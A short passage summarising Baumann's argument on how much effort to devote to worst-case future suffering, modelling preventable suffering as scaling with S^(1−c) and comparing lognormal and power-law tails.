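Baumann thinks there is as much reason to focus on futures people can improve as on futures that contain a lot of suffering. Ideally, one would estimate how much suffering an action prevents in each scenario and weight the estimates by probability. In a scenario with total suffering S, the action prevents S multiplied by the fraction of suffering it removes.

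If the fraction of a scenario's suffering that a given effort prevents falls as S^(−c), where S is the scenario's total suffering and c measures how quickly scenarios become harder to change as they get worse, then the amount prevented is proportional to S^(1 − c). With c = 0.5, the same effort prevents 10 times as much suffering in a scenario that contains 100 times as much. Preventable suffering is therefore far less concentrated in the worst scenarios than total suffering is. In a lognormal model with a spread of 2, the worst 1 percent of scenarios contain 99 percent of expected suffering but only 49 percent of the suffering that effort would prevent. Under a power law with a tail index of 1.1, they contain 66 percent of expected suffering and 8 percent of what effort would prevent.

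If c is 1, the same effort prevents the same amount of suffering in every scenario, and if c is above 1, it prevents more in the milder ones. Nobody has measured c, and it may differ between causes. Resistance from people with hostile values suggests a high c. Suffering that continues only because nobody has checked for it might take little effort to reduce even in an enormous civilization, which suggests a c near zero.

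Baumann recommends devoting a significant part of resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. This recommendation depends on c as well as on the shape of the tail. It also lets people start working on the worst cases before anyone knows whether they dominate, for example by looking for those that would be easiest to prevent.
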